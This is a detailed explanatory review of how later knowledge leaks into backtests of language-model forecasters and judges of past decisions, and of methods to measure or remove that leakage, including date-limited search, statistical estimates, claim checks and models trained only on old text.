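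El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how common this is. For each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, they searched Google for pages from before the question opened and collected about 100 pages. They did the same with DuckDuckGo for 389 of the questions. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, then rated how much each page revealed about the answer. The table shows the share of questions with at least one page at or above each leakage level.

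| Most revealing page | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Later information on the topic | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| A weak hint | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| A major clue | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| The answer itself | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The ratings are reasonably reliable. The model gave the same rating as people on 76% of the 134 pages that both rated, and most disagreements were between neighbouring levels.

One question, opened in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a missile database from 2017 whose editors had kept adding launches through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose text contained no later information, but a list of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023.

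Checking a page's date doesn't always catch a leak. For a question about whether another country would join NATO before 2024, one page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined in 2023. A page can also give away an answer by what it leaves out. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran from 1951 to 2025 listed no war, which answers a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

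To measure the effect on forecasts, El Lahib and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b different sets of these pages for 93 questions from 2025, after the model's training cutoff.

| Pages supplied | Average number | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 |
| Only pages without later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Major clues and answers | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| Answers only | 2.6 | 0.129 |

The leaked pages cut the score by more than half, while more than 70 clean pages hardly helped. But these figures overstate the effect on a typical backtest. El Lahib and colleagues chose the 93 questions because each had at least one page that gave the answer, and then showed the model the leaked pages without the clean ones. A real system might read only ten of the 100 or so pages. If 2.6 of the 100 or so contained the answer and the system picked its ten at random, it would read at least one of those about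 23% of the time. But search engines put the most relevant pages first, so the true figure could be higher.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system, gives a much lower estimate. After checking 502 search records by hand, its developers estimated that 1.65% of results leaked later knowledge, and they concluded that this did not materially affect the system's scores. The two studies used different search services and counted different things. El Lahib and colleagues' headline figures are shares of questions, and a low rate per result can still affect many questions. If a system reads 50 results per question and each has an independent 1.65% chance of leaking, the share of questions with at least one leak is

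1 − (1 − 0.0165)⁵⁰ ≈ 56%

Many of those leaks might be too vague to change a forecast, so this doesn't contradict the developers' conclusion.

*OracleProto* tested search with a date limit alone and with a second language model that also removed results containing information from after that date. Four models answered 300 questions and were scored out of 100. GLM-5 scored 45.5 without search, 56.1 with both safeguards and 72.5 with the date limit alone. All four models scored between 12.7 and 16.4 points higher with the date limit alone than with both safeguards. The best and worst of the 27 model configurations in the main test were 11.0 points apart, so the choice of search filter could affect scores more than the choice of model.

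Some of those extra points were legitimate, because the second model also removed harmless results, such as schedules for future events. It kept only 40% to 43% of the results, and an audit still found later facts in 1.37% of those.

### Results ranked by later interest

A search can leak later information even if every page is old and unedited, because today's search engine ranks the pages. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, and the results featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. A search for "Yamal" among pages from the first half of 2022 returned, in the top five, a discussion of the footballer Lamine Yamal, who was then 14 and known mainly to Barcelona fans. For comparison, they searched for "June 18" with a date limit and found no such slant.

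They can't see how Google ranks its results, so they present these cases as strong hints rather than proof. To see how the leak would work, suppose that 20 articles from 2023 discuss whether Israel will attack Iran, and ten expect an attack. If Israel does attack, people link to the articles that were right, and the first ten search results might then include eight of them. A model in the backtest would find the experts eight to two in favour of an attack, although a reader in 2023 would have found them evenly divided.

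A tester can avoid this by ranking pages with a simple word-matching formula or an older search model that wasn't trained on later data. These methods give worse search results, which may make the forecaster look weaker than it is.

### Wrong cutoffs and system prompts

Developers publish a model's knowledge cutoff to tell users when its knowledge may be out of date, not to guarantee that a test is fair. OpenAI gives October 2023 as the cutoff for GPT-4o. When asked when Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, the August 2024 version of the model answered that it had no record of a meeting. When Paleka and colleagues added a system prompt saying its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15, and the city, San Francisco. The model may have guessed, because newspapers were already discussing a November meeting in October.

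The system prompt can also reveal the answer. The one for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly stated that Donald Trump had been inaugurated on January 20, 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. If a tester used the app to ask, as of December 2024, whether the inauguration would go ahead on that date, the model could read the answer in its instructions. Testers can avoid this by using the developer's API and writing their own system prompt.

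Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff or using only events from after the model's release. The second option shortens the period available for testing, because models are released after their cutoff. Developers also replace their models quickly, so a tester who waits for enough questions to resolve may end up testing a model that few people still use.

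### Published results in doubt

In 2024, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, claimed in *AI forecasting bots incoming* that its GPT-4o system forecast at a superhuman level, about as well as crowds of experienced people. On 177 resolved Metaculus questions, the system's accuracy was 87.7% and the crowd's was 87.0%.

Readers soon questioned the search. One searched for "Israel attack on Iran", a topic from CAIS's own example, with results limited to before October 2023. The first result was dated August 2022 but included updates from April 2024. After reading the code, the same reader acknowledged that it checked when pages were last updated, though probably not reliably. CAIS's team said its checks were more careful than critics had assumed.

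Halawi then ran the system on 324 questions that had opened after November 2023. Its Brier score was 0.195, much worse than the crowd's 0.141. He also pointed out that GPT-4o could state that Mike Johnson had become Speaker of the US House of Representatives in late October 2023, the subject of a Metaculus question. His rerun was informal, and the new questions may have suited the system less well, so the whole difference can't be attributed to leakage.

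*Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, a critique by the forecasting company FutureSearch, raised a similar problem with a 2024 study by Hsieh and colleagues. That study compared forecasts people made on April 15, 2024, with forecasts models made later, and relied on Google's date limit to keep the models from seeing news from in between. FutureSearch thought much better of Halawi and colleagues' study, though it objected to how the study's conclusions were presented. The company acknowledges that it has a commercial interest in the subject, because simple systems with superhuman forecasting ability would make much of its work obsolete.

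None of this proves that the published scores are too high, as Paleka and colleagues acknowledge. They offer only reasons why the scores are hard to trust.

### Frozen collections and live forecasting

A tester can give the model a fixed collection of articles instead of filtering the web. *FutureSim* (2026) uses 7.36 million news articles from 141 sources, published between January 2023 and March 2026. Its agents (models that can take several steps and use tools) see only articles dated up to the current simulated day and can't use the web.

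Limiting agents to a stored set of articles gives them a narrower view than a real forecaster would have, and someone has to keep adding articles as newer models need newer questions. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) objects to losing the live web, and its own system lets agents search the live web through a filter. According to *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), that filter receives the correct answer along with the question, so the outcome can affect which pages the agent sees.

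Even a filter that catches every leak can make a model look better at forecasting than it is. Suppose an article in March confidently predicts that a merger will fail, and its editor updates it in May to report that the merger went through. The filter removes the article because of the update. A forecaster in March would have read the mistaken prediction and perhaps believed it, but the model in the backtest is not given the article.

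Live forecasting avoids these problems by asking about events that haven't happened yet, so the model can search freely without finding the outcome. The main drawback is the wait for results. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes submitting forecasts to FutureX, a live test with new questions every week, and receiving results about two weeks later. Questions about events a year away take a year to score. A tester also can't repeat the same live test on a newer model, because the answers are public by then. Forecasts must be made on time, so the study excluded ForecastBench predictions completed late, when an agent could have looked up what happened.

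Models have done worse against humans in live contests than in some backtests. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's analyses up to May 2026, reports that teams of top human forecasters beat teams of the best bots in each of four quarterly contests, though one of the leads was not statistically significant. The last contest covered the second quarter of 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current models. In May 2026, the top humans still led individual bots on Metaculus's leaderboard, but the bots were improving steadily, and a straight-line projection had them catching up around June 2027.

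A live test can still give a misleading picture of a model's own judgment. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that GPT-4.5's forecasts on ForecastBench had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. This suggests the model was mostly copying the prices, though Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the comparison. Paleka and colleagues recommend measuring how much a model improves on the crowd's forecast instead of how closely it matches the crowd.

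### Decisions chosen because they became famous

Someone testing how well a model judges historical decisions will probably start with famous ones, which creates similar leaks. Suppose officials make 1,000 decisions, each with a 10% risk of disaster, and 100 end badly. Half of the disasters become famous but only 2% of the successes do, which gives 50 famous disasters and 18 famous successes. About 74% of the famous decisions ended in disaster, even though each carried a 10% risk. On these cases, a model that calls every decision reckless will seem to have better judgment than one that correctly puts the risk at 10%.

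The choice of question can reveal the outcome. NASA launched 24 space shuttle missions before the *Challenger* disaster in January 1986, and hardly anyone asks whether it should have launched the ninth. A model asked whether a particular launch was justified can therefore guess that something went wrong, even if the tester has removed the name and date.

Limiting the case file to documents from before the decision doesn't solve this either. After *Challenger*, investigators collected and published the engineers' warnings about the effect of cold on the rocket's seals. Nobody searched as hard for warnings about launches that went well. Like the search results about Iran, a *Challenger* case file would contain only genuine documents from the time but make the danger look clearer than it was before the launch.

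A fairer set would include every decision of one kind, such as all the interest rate decisions a central bank made over ten years. Most would be dull, and many would have few records, so the model would have less information to use. The tester would also have to write the case files without knowing, or at least without using, what happened next.

A tester can do the equivalent of live forecasting by having a model rate decisions before anyone knows how they will turn out, and saving the ratings. Once the outcomes are known, the tester can show them to the same model and see whether its ratings change. This gives a baseline that no tester can obtain for *Challenger* or the swine flu programme, but the outcomes may take years to arrive, and the developer may have withdrawn the model by then.

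## Estimating how much leaked knowledge improved a score

Once testers have run a backtest, they can't keep later knowledge out of it, but they can try to estimate how much that knowledge improved the score. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie estimate this statistically from the scores on many questions. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang and colleagues take the reasons a model gives for a single prediction and check when each one became known.

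### Honest error and measured error

The statistical method uses three quantities for each question:

- the time from the model's training cutoff to the date the question resolved, which is negative if the model could have learned the answer in training
- the question's difficulty, judged by the crowd's forecast from before it resolved
- the honest error, meaning the Brier score the model would have had if it had used only legitimate information

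Leakage is then an average over the questions that resolved before the cutoff:

leakage = average honest error − average measured error

adjusted Brier score = measured Brier score + leakage

Nobody can observe the error a model would have made without leaked knowledge on questions from before its cutoff. Comparing its scores before and after the cutoff doesn't reveal that error either, because the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty. Suppose the error without leakage would have been 0.25 on the earlier questions, which were harder, and 0.20 on the later ones. If leakage lowers the earlier error by 0.05, the model scores 0.20 on both sets and the comparison shows no leakage.

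Zhang and Stadie prove a general version of this. If the measured error before the cutoff is 0.12, the forecasts and outcomes alone are consistent with any leakage from 0 to 0.88, however many questions the tester adds. The range is wide because they assume almost nothing about the honest error. The tester needs information from outside the backtest to narrow it.

### Where leakage is largest

To work out where leakage matters most, Zhang and Stadie assume, much as Gao, Jiang and Yan did for market forecasts, that a remembered outcome pulls the forecast part of the way towards the truth. If w is how far it pulls, from 0 to 1, the leakage on one question is

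leakage = honest error × w × (2 − w)

Suppose a model would have given an event a 30% chance without leaked knowledge, and the event happened. Its squared error would have been (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49, and remembering the outcome with w = 0.5 lowers that error by about 0.37. If the forecast without leaked knowledge had been 90%, the error would have been only 0.01, and the same memory would have lowered it by less than 0.01.

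Leakage is therefore largest when the outcome was a surprise, as it was for the *Challenger* launch.

### Two substitutes for the missing error

One way to estimate the honest error is to use a control, a second model that could not have learned any of the answers. Suppose the model under test scores 0.12 on the earlier questions and 0.20 on the later ones, while the control scores 0.19 and 0.22. The control's 0.03 can't come from leakage, so it must come from difficulty or from knowledge going out of date. Subtracting it gives

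leakage = (0.20 − 0.12) − (0.22 − 0.19) = 0.05

and the adjusted score on the earlier questions is 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17.

The control can be weaker than the model under test, but the estimate is valid only if both models' scores would change by the same amount without leakage. A much weaker control can violate this condition. If its knowledge is years out of date, it may do equally badly on both sets, and the estimated effect of leakage would then be the whole difference of 0.08.

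The other way is to look for a sudden rise in error at the model's own cutoff, as Li and colleagues also did. This works only if error without leakage changes gradually, and it measures leakage only for questions that resolved close to the cutoff. To adjust the whole score, the tester has to assume that, without leakage, errors on earlier questions would have followed the same pattern as errors after the cutoff.

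Suppose a model's error is 0.20 in the first quarter after its cutoff, 0.21 in the second and 0.22 in the third. Extending a straight line back through these points gives an estimated error without leakage of 0.16 for the fourth quarter before the cutoff. If the measured error for that quarter is 0.13, leakage lowered it by 0.03. But if the error without leakage was level at 0.20 before the cutoff, leakage lowered it by 0.07. Both curves fit the post-cutoff data equally well. The straight line also reaches zero error in the twentieth quarter before the cutoff, which no forecaster could achieve without leaked knowledge.

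Zhang and Stadie report that their data on programming problems did not support this assumption. They therefore limit their claims about real models to leakage around a given date, and advise testers not to use such a figure to correct the whole score.

### Testing the method on planted leaks

To check the method against a known answer, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, on the same 95 million tokens of text, which included invented news articles about real forecasting questions. For one copy the articles stated the outcomes, and for the other the researchers removed them. They treated April 2026 as the cutoff and randomly varied the number of articles for each of 988 questions from 0 to 64.

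The informed copy had no advantage on questions without an article. One article improved its Brier score by about 0.01, 16 by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. With 64 articles, the improvement was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 on the hardest. The formula predicted this pattern fairly well but overestimated leakage on the hardest questions, where the model made less use of the articles.

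The informed copy's score also worsened by 0.052 at the pretend cutoff, compared with 0.012 for the other copy, so the method had detected the leak and its date. But the true average benefit on the earlier questions was only 0.024, so adding 0.052 to the backtest score would have been about twice the correction needed.

Part of the excess was a side effect of the planted articles. Because 83% of the outcomes they reported were "no", the informed copy became more likely to answer "no" to any question. This hurt its score only slightly before the pretend cutoff, when few answers were "yes", but more afterwards, when over a third were. Ordinary training data would probably have a smaller side effect, since these articles were unusually concentrated.

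### What the method found in real models

The clearest results come from LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated programming problems known to have been in earlier models' training data. Relative to newer models, GPT-4o's success rate fell by 9.0 percentage points at its October 2023 cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 9.5 points at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model showed a significant drop at any other date tested.

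The same test gave an estimate of −11.9 points for GPT-5, but helpful leakage can't produce a negative estimate. The comparison models had improved more than GPT-5 on the later problems, so the assumption that they would change together had failed. The failure was detectable because the estimate was negative, but a similar mismatch in the other direction would have looked like leakage.

Zhang and Stadie compared forecasts on questions that resolved before and after July 2025, using GPT-5 as the control. A positive figure means the model did better on the earlier questions.

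| Model | Difference before adjustment | Difference after subtracting GPT-5's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.060 | 0.020 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.039 | 0.000 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.024 | −0.016 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.009 | −0.031 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.006 | −0.034 |

None of the adjusted figures is significantly above zero. The choice of control model matters a lot, since using the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo raised Qwen's figure from 0.020 to 0.055.

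These results don't rule out leakage in the five models. The test could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.046 to 0.098, depending on the model, so it could have missed a leak as large as the planted one. Qwen's developer gives the model's training cutoff only as 2026, so both sets may contain answers that were in its training data, and any leakage that helped equally with both would have cancelled out.

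The drop of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's cutoff remains the only sign of leakage detected in a forecasting model. The same test at dates with no cutoff produced changes of up to 0.048, so the drop is larger than these chance changes, but not by much. As the planted leak showed, the drop also can't simply be added to GPT-5.5's score.

### One rationale, claim by claim

Zhang and colleagues start with the model's rationale, the reasons it gives for its prediction. In an example from a revised version of their paper, Qwen3.5-35B had to predict, as of September 1, 2018, whether Elon Musk would be sanctioned for a tweet about buying out Tesla. A second language model checked the seven factual claims in Qwen3.5-35B's rationale.

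Three claims described the tweet, the jump in Tesla's share price and the announcement of a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigation, all in August. Three more referred to Musk's settlement with the SEC. Qwen had dated these claims to late August, but a search showed that the settlement came on September 29, so they were leaked. The last claim was that Musk had to pay a $20 million fine, which revealed the answer, so it needed no date check.

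The method then measures how much each claim influenced the prediction. It gives the model different subsets of the claims and records how adding each claim changes the prediction. The average change is the claim's Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a result among its contributors.

Suppose there are just two claims, one about the investigation and one about the settlement. The model puts the chance of a sanction at 20% with neither claim, 40% with the investigation alone, 90% with the settlement alone and 95% with both. The two influences, in percentage points, are

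investigation: ((40 − 20) + (95 − 90)) / 2 = 12.5

settlement: ((90 − 20) + (95 − 40)) / 2 = 62.5

The settlement is the leaked claim, so the leakage rate is 62.5 / 75 ≈ 83%, although only half the claims are leaked. In the real example, four of the seven claims were leaked and accounted for 46% of the influence. The claim about the fine had the most influence.

Sorting claims into categories reduces the number of searches but can introduce errors. The checker misclassified the three August events as timeless definitions, which need no date check. This didn't cause it to miss any leaks, because all three events came before September 1, but a later event misclassified the same way would have gone undetected.

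A claim can also count as leaked when the model has made it up. When asked about an obscure appeal over disability benefits, Qwen gave five reasons that all described the court's ruling. The paper treats this as memory of the outcome, but Qwen dated the ruling to January 11, 2018, instead of February 27, so it may have invented a likely ruling that happened to be right.

### Court cases, basketball salaries and pandemic shares

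The February 2026 version of the paper tested Claude Sonnet 4 on three tasks: predicting the winners of 98 US Supreme Court cases, estimating the annual pay in 152 basketball contracts, and producing 100 rankings of five shares each by their returns. The returns covered December 2019 to June 2020, which included the start of the pandemic.

Zhang and colleagues compared a prompt that mentioned no date, a prompt that told the model to use only information from before the cutoff date, and their own procedure, TimeSPEC. In TimeSPEC, the model searches for pages from before the cutoff and writes a draft. A checker then dates the claims in the draft. If any are leaked, the model writes a new version, and the checker examines that too. The model then makes its final prediction using only the approved claims.

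The table gives each method's accuracy, followed by the share of influence that came from leaked claims.

| Method | Court cases (Brier score) | Salaries (relative error) | Shares (rank correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No date mentioned | 0.205, 0.3% leaked | 0.256, 24.0% leaked | 0.543, 17.1% leaked |
| Date instruction | 0.201, 0.1% leaked | 0.344, 16.9% leaked | 0.523, 3.4% leaked |
| TimeSPEC | 0.228, 0.8% leaked | 0.379, 6.0% leaked | 0.167, 0.1% leaked |

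For shares, a correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means one no better than chance. The date instruction cut the measured leakage by four-fifths but hardly changed the accuracy of the rankings. If knowledge of the pandemic explains that accuracy, as Zhang and colleagues argue, the instruction mainly made the model mention the pandemic less while it continued to use what it knew.

The low correlation with TimeSPEC is closer to what a forecaster without knowledge of the outcomes might have achieved, but TimeSPEC doesn't guarantee that such knowledge played no part. The model that makes the final prediction still has the outcomes in its weights and has only been instructed to use the approved claims alone. In one example from the revised version, TimeSPEC ranked Moderna first among five healthcare shares, citing the company's recovery in 2019. Moderna did come first, because of its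 Covid-19 vaccine, but the prediction's 0% leakage rate can't show whether the model would have chosen it without that information.

A forecast that avoids leaked knowledge can also lose accuracy through unrelated errors. For Kevin Durant's 2019 contract, worth $41.06 million a year, TimeSPEC predicted $29.5 million. The paper describes this as roughly the league's maximum salary, but elsewhere in the same example it treats $39.9 million as the maximum known at the time. A forecast of $39.9 million would have been within 3% of the real salary without any leak.

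### Search and self-checking

The revised version also tests two simpler methods, this time with Qwen3.5-35B on slightly different sets of cases. The figures again give the share of influence that comes from leaked claims.

| Method | Court cases | Salaries | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date instruction | 11.7% | 58.5% | 26.0% |
| Date instruction and date-limited search | 32.5% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
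| Date instruction and claim checks without search | 5.6% | 11.3% | 10.2% |
| TimeSPEC | 5.9% | 12.8% | 12.2% |

Adding a date-limited search increased leakage in every task, which fits El Lahib and colleagues' finding that such searches often return information from after the date limit. Checking the claims sharply reduced leakage, but TimeSPEC's additional searches did not lower these averages further.

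The leakage rates for the last two methods may be too low. While the model prepares its answer, the checker follows the same instructions that the researchers later use to measure leakage, so the later evaluation is likely to miss the same leaked claims. In the Durant example, the checker without search missed the leaked contract because the model had dated it vaguely to "late June 2019". The later evaluation caught it only by looking up the date.

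### Using the methods on a single decision

The statistical method can't show whether a single judgment is fair. Even in the planted test, the benefit varied more than tenfold between easy and hard questions, so an average is a poor estimate for any one answer. The method also needs many questions with known answers on both sides of a cutoff, so it can't be applied to a rating of the 1976 swine flu programme.

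A tester can apply the claim-by-claim method to a single rating. For example, they could ask a model to rate the decision to vaccinate, split its reasons into claims, and see how far the rating moves when they remove the claims about the paralysing illness. If it moves a lot, they have good reason to reject the rating.

Finding no leaked claims would be much weaker evidence that the rating is fair, given the clean traces in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. The method also leaves out opinions and speculation, because they can't be dated. If the model calls the officials "hasty", the check can't show whether it would have chosen that word without knowing that the pandemic never came.

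## Removing later knowledge by training or by adjusting the output

A model trained on nothing written after spring 1976 could not use how the year ended to judge the officials hasty. Some researchers have tried to build such judges by training models only on old text. Others start with a modern model and either adjust its word choices as it generates text or train it to reason only from evidence available by a given date.

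### A model trained on text up to 1913

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on English text from 1700 to 1913. The corpus has about 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Books from Harvard Library make up 97.7% of it, and the rest includes parliamentary debates, scientific papers and records of London's Central Criminal Court.

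Scans of old books often contain newer material, such as library stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses. Luo and colleagues wrote rules to remove these. They also built the model's vocabulary from the corpus to keep modern words out.

After this training, a model can only continue a text. Developers usually teach it to answer questions by training it on examples written by people or by modern models, which would bring modern knowledge back in. Luo and colleagues based the answers on old documents instead. Each answer could use only words from its source passage and a short list of function words such as "the", and any number had to appear in the passage. A program rejected answers that broke these rules.

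Claude Opus wrote questions to fit the first 1,000 answers, and people checked them for later knowledge. TypewriterLM then learned to write such questions, and a modern model filtered the results for coherence, leaving another 287,860 examples. Modern models therefore influenced the questions and the selection of examples, although the answers kept to the old vocabulary.

### Testing for events after the cutoff

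To look for leaks, Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of 1700 to 2025. They first measured how much each description surprised the model:

bits per byte = −log₂(probability the model gives the description) / length in bytes

The average for TypewriterLM rose from 1.235 for events before its cutoff to 1.604 for later ones. This rise would be expected if the model had not read about the later events, but an average can't show whether information about a few of them leaked into its training data.

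They therefore also asked the model what each event was and when it happened, using the 1,744 events that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could describe and date correctly. Gemini marked the answers. The strict standard required the right year and some correct information that was not in the question, while the relaxed standard did not require the year. The table compares TypewriterLM with two other models trained on old text.

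| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events recalled (strict / relaxed) | Later events recalled (strict / relaxed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% / 13.5% | 0.0% / 0.2% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 0.9% |

The leakage rates are low partly because these models recall so little of anything. TypewriterLM showed knowledge of only 20.3% of the events it could legitimately have read about. If it recalls leaked events equally often, the share of later events that got into its training text is about

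0.006 / 0.203 ≈ 3%

The true share could be higher, since a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents than an old one and is harder to recall. It could also be lower if some answers were lucky guesses.

TypewriterLM could state that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and an earlier version could describe the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both leaks to a probable source in the library's records, which can date journals and other serials by the year the series began. A series on American mineral resources that began in 1882 therefore passed the filter, including a volume that described the new Czechoslovak republic. The journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789, passed for the same reason.

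Luo and colleagues point out that the test also can't detect social values from after 1913. This matters for judging decisions because a rating depends on the judge's standards as well as the facts.

### What a model loses by reading only old text

Luo and colleagues compared the models on school science questions and on a test of predicting how everyday situations continue. The table shows the share of correct answers before the models were trained to follow instructions. Random guessing would get about 25%.

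| Model | Text up to | Easier science | Harder science | Everyday situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

TypewriterLM scores well below Qwen3-4B, a smaller model that is far weaker than today's leading ones. Some of the gap comes from the modern wording of the tests. When Luo and colleagues removed everyday situations that involved modern topics and rewrote others in old prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0% and Qwen's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, which narrowed Qwen's lead from 30 points to 14.

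TypewriterLM was not asked to rate decisions. A model that barely beats guessing on harder science questions would probably be a poor judge of whether a surgeon had weighed the risks properly, even if it did not know the outcome.

### Prompting and fine-tuning compared with old text

Training a model from scratch is expensive, so Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, tested whether a modern model could imitate early twentieth-century prose instead. They gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date and asked it to continue in the same style. They compared it with GPT-1914, a 774-million-parameter model they had trained only on books from 1880 to 1914.

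Underwood and colleagues used another model, trained to date prose by its style, to estimate when each continuation was written. They then measured how far these estimates differed from those for the real books, on a scale where 0 means no difference. GPT-1914 scored 0.006. GPT-4o scored 0.310 when given one example, and giving it twenty did not help (0.350).

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples, worked much better. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.002 after fine-tuning on about 2,000 passages from the period. But the dating model probably relied on rough features of style, so Underwood and colleagues also recruited expert readers.

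This test used 250 passages on topics that people now understand differently. One was about beri-beri, which many doctors at the time blamed on a fungus and doctors today attribute to a poor diet. Readers saw four answers to the same question and had to pick the one from a real book.

| Source of the answer | Share of times readers picked it |
|---|---|
| Real book from 1905–1914 | 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 30% |
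| GPT-4o | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4% |

The readers did not pick the fine-tuned model's answers and the real ones equally often, so they could still tell them apart to some extent. Fine-tuning made the answers more convincing but left some signs of later knowledge. This could matter in judging a doctor from 1913 who treated beri-beri as an infection, because a model that sounds Edwardian may still contain information about the real cause.

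The prompted models' answers sometimes revealed later knowledge through disclaimers such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that x", which nobody in 1914 could have written. These disclaimers appeared in up to 20% of answers, depending on the model.

Underwood and colleagues tentatively conclude that reliable simulation of the past may require training on period text, which they call the only method guaranteed to avoid anachronism. Luo and colleagues' misdated serials show that this guarantee holds only if the dates in the library catalogue are correct. The test with human readers did not include GPT-1914, and Underwood and colleagues acknowledge that its writing is less fluent and less well argued than that of the modern models.

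*Chronologic* (2026), a newer test of how well models represent the past, shows a similar trade-off between keeping to a period and knowing about it. When the models wrote their own answers, the conversational version of Talkie-1930 scored 87.7 for fidelity to the date and 22.6 for knowledge. Qwen2.5 72B, a much larger modern model, scored 13.8 and 50.2.

### Larger models and a missing period

Talkie-1930 is the largest of these historical models. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) report that they trained the 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation, but on text from the web. Talkie did worse than the twin on average, but removing questions that would make no sense to somebody in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

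Poor scans explain some of the rest. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old text learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Better transcription could therefore improve historical models without adding later documents, but Levine and colleagues also found that modern transcription software can insert modern facts.

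The 13-billion-parameter version of Talkie also leaks some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, although Luo and colleagues found no leaks with their strict test. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate Talkie's answers when training it to hold conversations, and they accept that this made its behaviour more modern. In April 2026, they were training a larger model, comparable to GPT-3, and hoped to release it that summer.

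Other projects have produced models with other cutoff dates. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918. It reports that the Ranke-4B models have 4 billion parameters and cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and that ChronoGPT has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* describes models of up to 4 billion parameters, with a version for every month from 2013 to 2024. Luo and colleagues mention a family of much smaller models with cutoffs from 1900 to 1963.

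None of these models has a cutoff between 1964 and 1998, so none stops shortly before the 1976 swine flu programme or the *Challenger* launch. Copyright may be one reason. Levine and colleagues stopped at 1930 because later works are not yet in the public domain in the United States. A model with a 1963 cutoff would have no hindsight about the swine flu programme, but it would also not know about the 1968 flu pandemic, which the officials remembered.

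A cutoff also doesn't remove hindsight about events that happened well before it. TypewriterLM's corpus includes a century of writing on Napoleon's invasion of Russia in 1812, most of it by people who knew that the campaign had destroyed his army. A tester who asks TypewriterLM whether the invasion was reasonable therefore faces the same problem as one who asks a modern model about swine flu. To avoid this, the training text has to end just before the decision being judged. Even GPT-1914 may be unsuitable for judging the decisions that led to war in the summer of 1914, because its training data include books published that year.

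Weak historical models can still serve as a baseline. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) asked models about past economic growth and gave them only a date. They scored the answers by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. Models whose training data could not have contained the answers still scored up to 0.64, because they had general expectations about dates and eras. A modern model could therefore score 0.64 on such questions without remembering the answers.

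### Adjusting the output with two small models

Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, keep the modern model and change its output. They fine-tune two small models, one on the material to forget and one on the material to keep, and use these models' scores for each candidate for the next token to correct those of the large model:

adjusted score = large model's score + α × (keep model's score − forget model's score)

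A candidate loses score if the forget model favours it more than the keep model does, and α sets the strength of the correction. The scores are logarithms of probabilities, apart from a constant, so the same rule in probabilities is

adjusted probability ∝ large × (keep / forget)^α

The tester then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the question is which of two companies Microsoft might buy, and one of them is Activision Blizzard, which it later did buy. The large model gives Activision 80%, the forget model 90% and the keep model 30%. With α = 1, the two results are

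Activision: 0.8 × 0.3 / 0.9 ≈ 0.27

the other company: 0.2 × 0.7 / 0.1 = 1.4

After rescaling, Activision's probability is 0.27 / 1.67 ≈ 16%. With α = 2, it would be about 1%. In a second version of the method, Merchant and Levy block the candidates that the forget model favours most relative to the keep model.

They tested both versions on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and used two 4-billion-parameter Gemma models to correct it. They chose 41 mergers that the large model usually remembered and the small one usually didn't, split them into two sets, and made the model forget each set in turn. The prompt set the date at the end of the year before a merger and asked which companies the buyer might consider. Both versions significantly reduced how often Gemma named the real target.

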